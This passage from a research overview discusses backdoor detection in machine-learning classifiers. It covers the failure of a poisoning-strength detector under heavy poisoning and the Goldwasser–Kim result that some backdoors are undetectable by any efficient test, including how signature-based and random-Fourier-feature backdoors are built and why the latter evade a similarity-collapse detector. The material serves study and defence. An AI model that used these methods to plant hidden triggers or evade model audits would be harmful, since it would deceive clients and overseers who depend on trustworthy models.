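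A very effective attack was harder to detect. When 5% of the samples were poisoned with wrong labels, the AUROC of the estimated strengths was only 60.9% in one of the two tests. Each network was trained on half the data, which included about 1,250 poisoned samples. The network had already learned the trigger from these, so adding another had almost no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. Training each network on 30% of the data, with about 750 poisoned samples, raised the AUROC to 99.3%.

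This failure shows a gap in the justification for the assumption. A large total increase means that strength is high for some value of k, but not necessarily for the value the method uses. Khaddaj and colleagues could correct the problem because they knew which samples were poisoned. Without that knowledge, a developer would have to try several sizes of training subset and train many networks for each.

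### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Even a defender who understands ordinary training perfectly may be unable to detect some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for a client who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company's method produces a backdoored classifier h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the classifier's answer by slightly changing an input.

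Let h be a classifier that an honest company would have produced, and let A be a test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

|P(A(h̃) = 1) − P(A(h) = 1)| is negligible

"Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the number that sets the security level. "Negligible" means that, as n grows, the difference eventually falls below 1 divided by any fixed power of n. Any practical test is therefore almost equally likely to flag an honest model and one with an undetectable backdoor.

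The theorem has several versions, which depend on what the tester can see:

| What the tester can see | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| All the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random Fourier features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| All the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU features | A problem called planted clique is hard |

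A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers use them to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, but much of modern cryptography depends on the first two.

The version that works for any classifier adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature in the input. Only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature, so a tester without the key has practically no chance of finding an input that activates the backdoor.

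In the Fourier version, the hidden layer consists of cosines with random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The company follows the prescribed training method but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to any input reverses the sign of nearly every hidden value, which reverses the answer.

This construction is also a clear example of a universal trigger without collapse. If two inputs have hidden vectors u and v, their triggered versions have approximately −u and −v. Since

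(−u)·(−v) = u·v

the average pairwise similarity stays almost exactly the same. A defender who knew the trigger and measured S with and without it would find no rise.

The theorem proves that there are backdoors no efficient test can find, but it does not show that the backdoors people encounter in practice are undetectable. A backdoor made in another way may leave obvious traces. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectability, because spectral methods can detect it.

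The versions that stay hidden when someone inspects the weights also apply only to very limited networks. In most modern networks, training changes every layer, which might destroy a pattern hidden in the initial random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call the Fourier construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The signature version works with any classifier, but someone who examines the network may notice the added check.

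The attacker also needs control over part of the training process. In the Fourier version, a client could prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers and checking that the company used them correctly. This would take a lot of resources, and it would not work if the client also relied on the company to design the training method.

The theorem concerns a tester who has not seen the trigger in use. The Fourier backdoor adds the same key to every input, so an operator who obtained one triggered input and its original could recover the key by subtracting one from the other.
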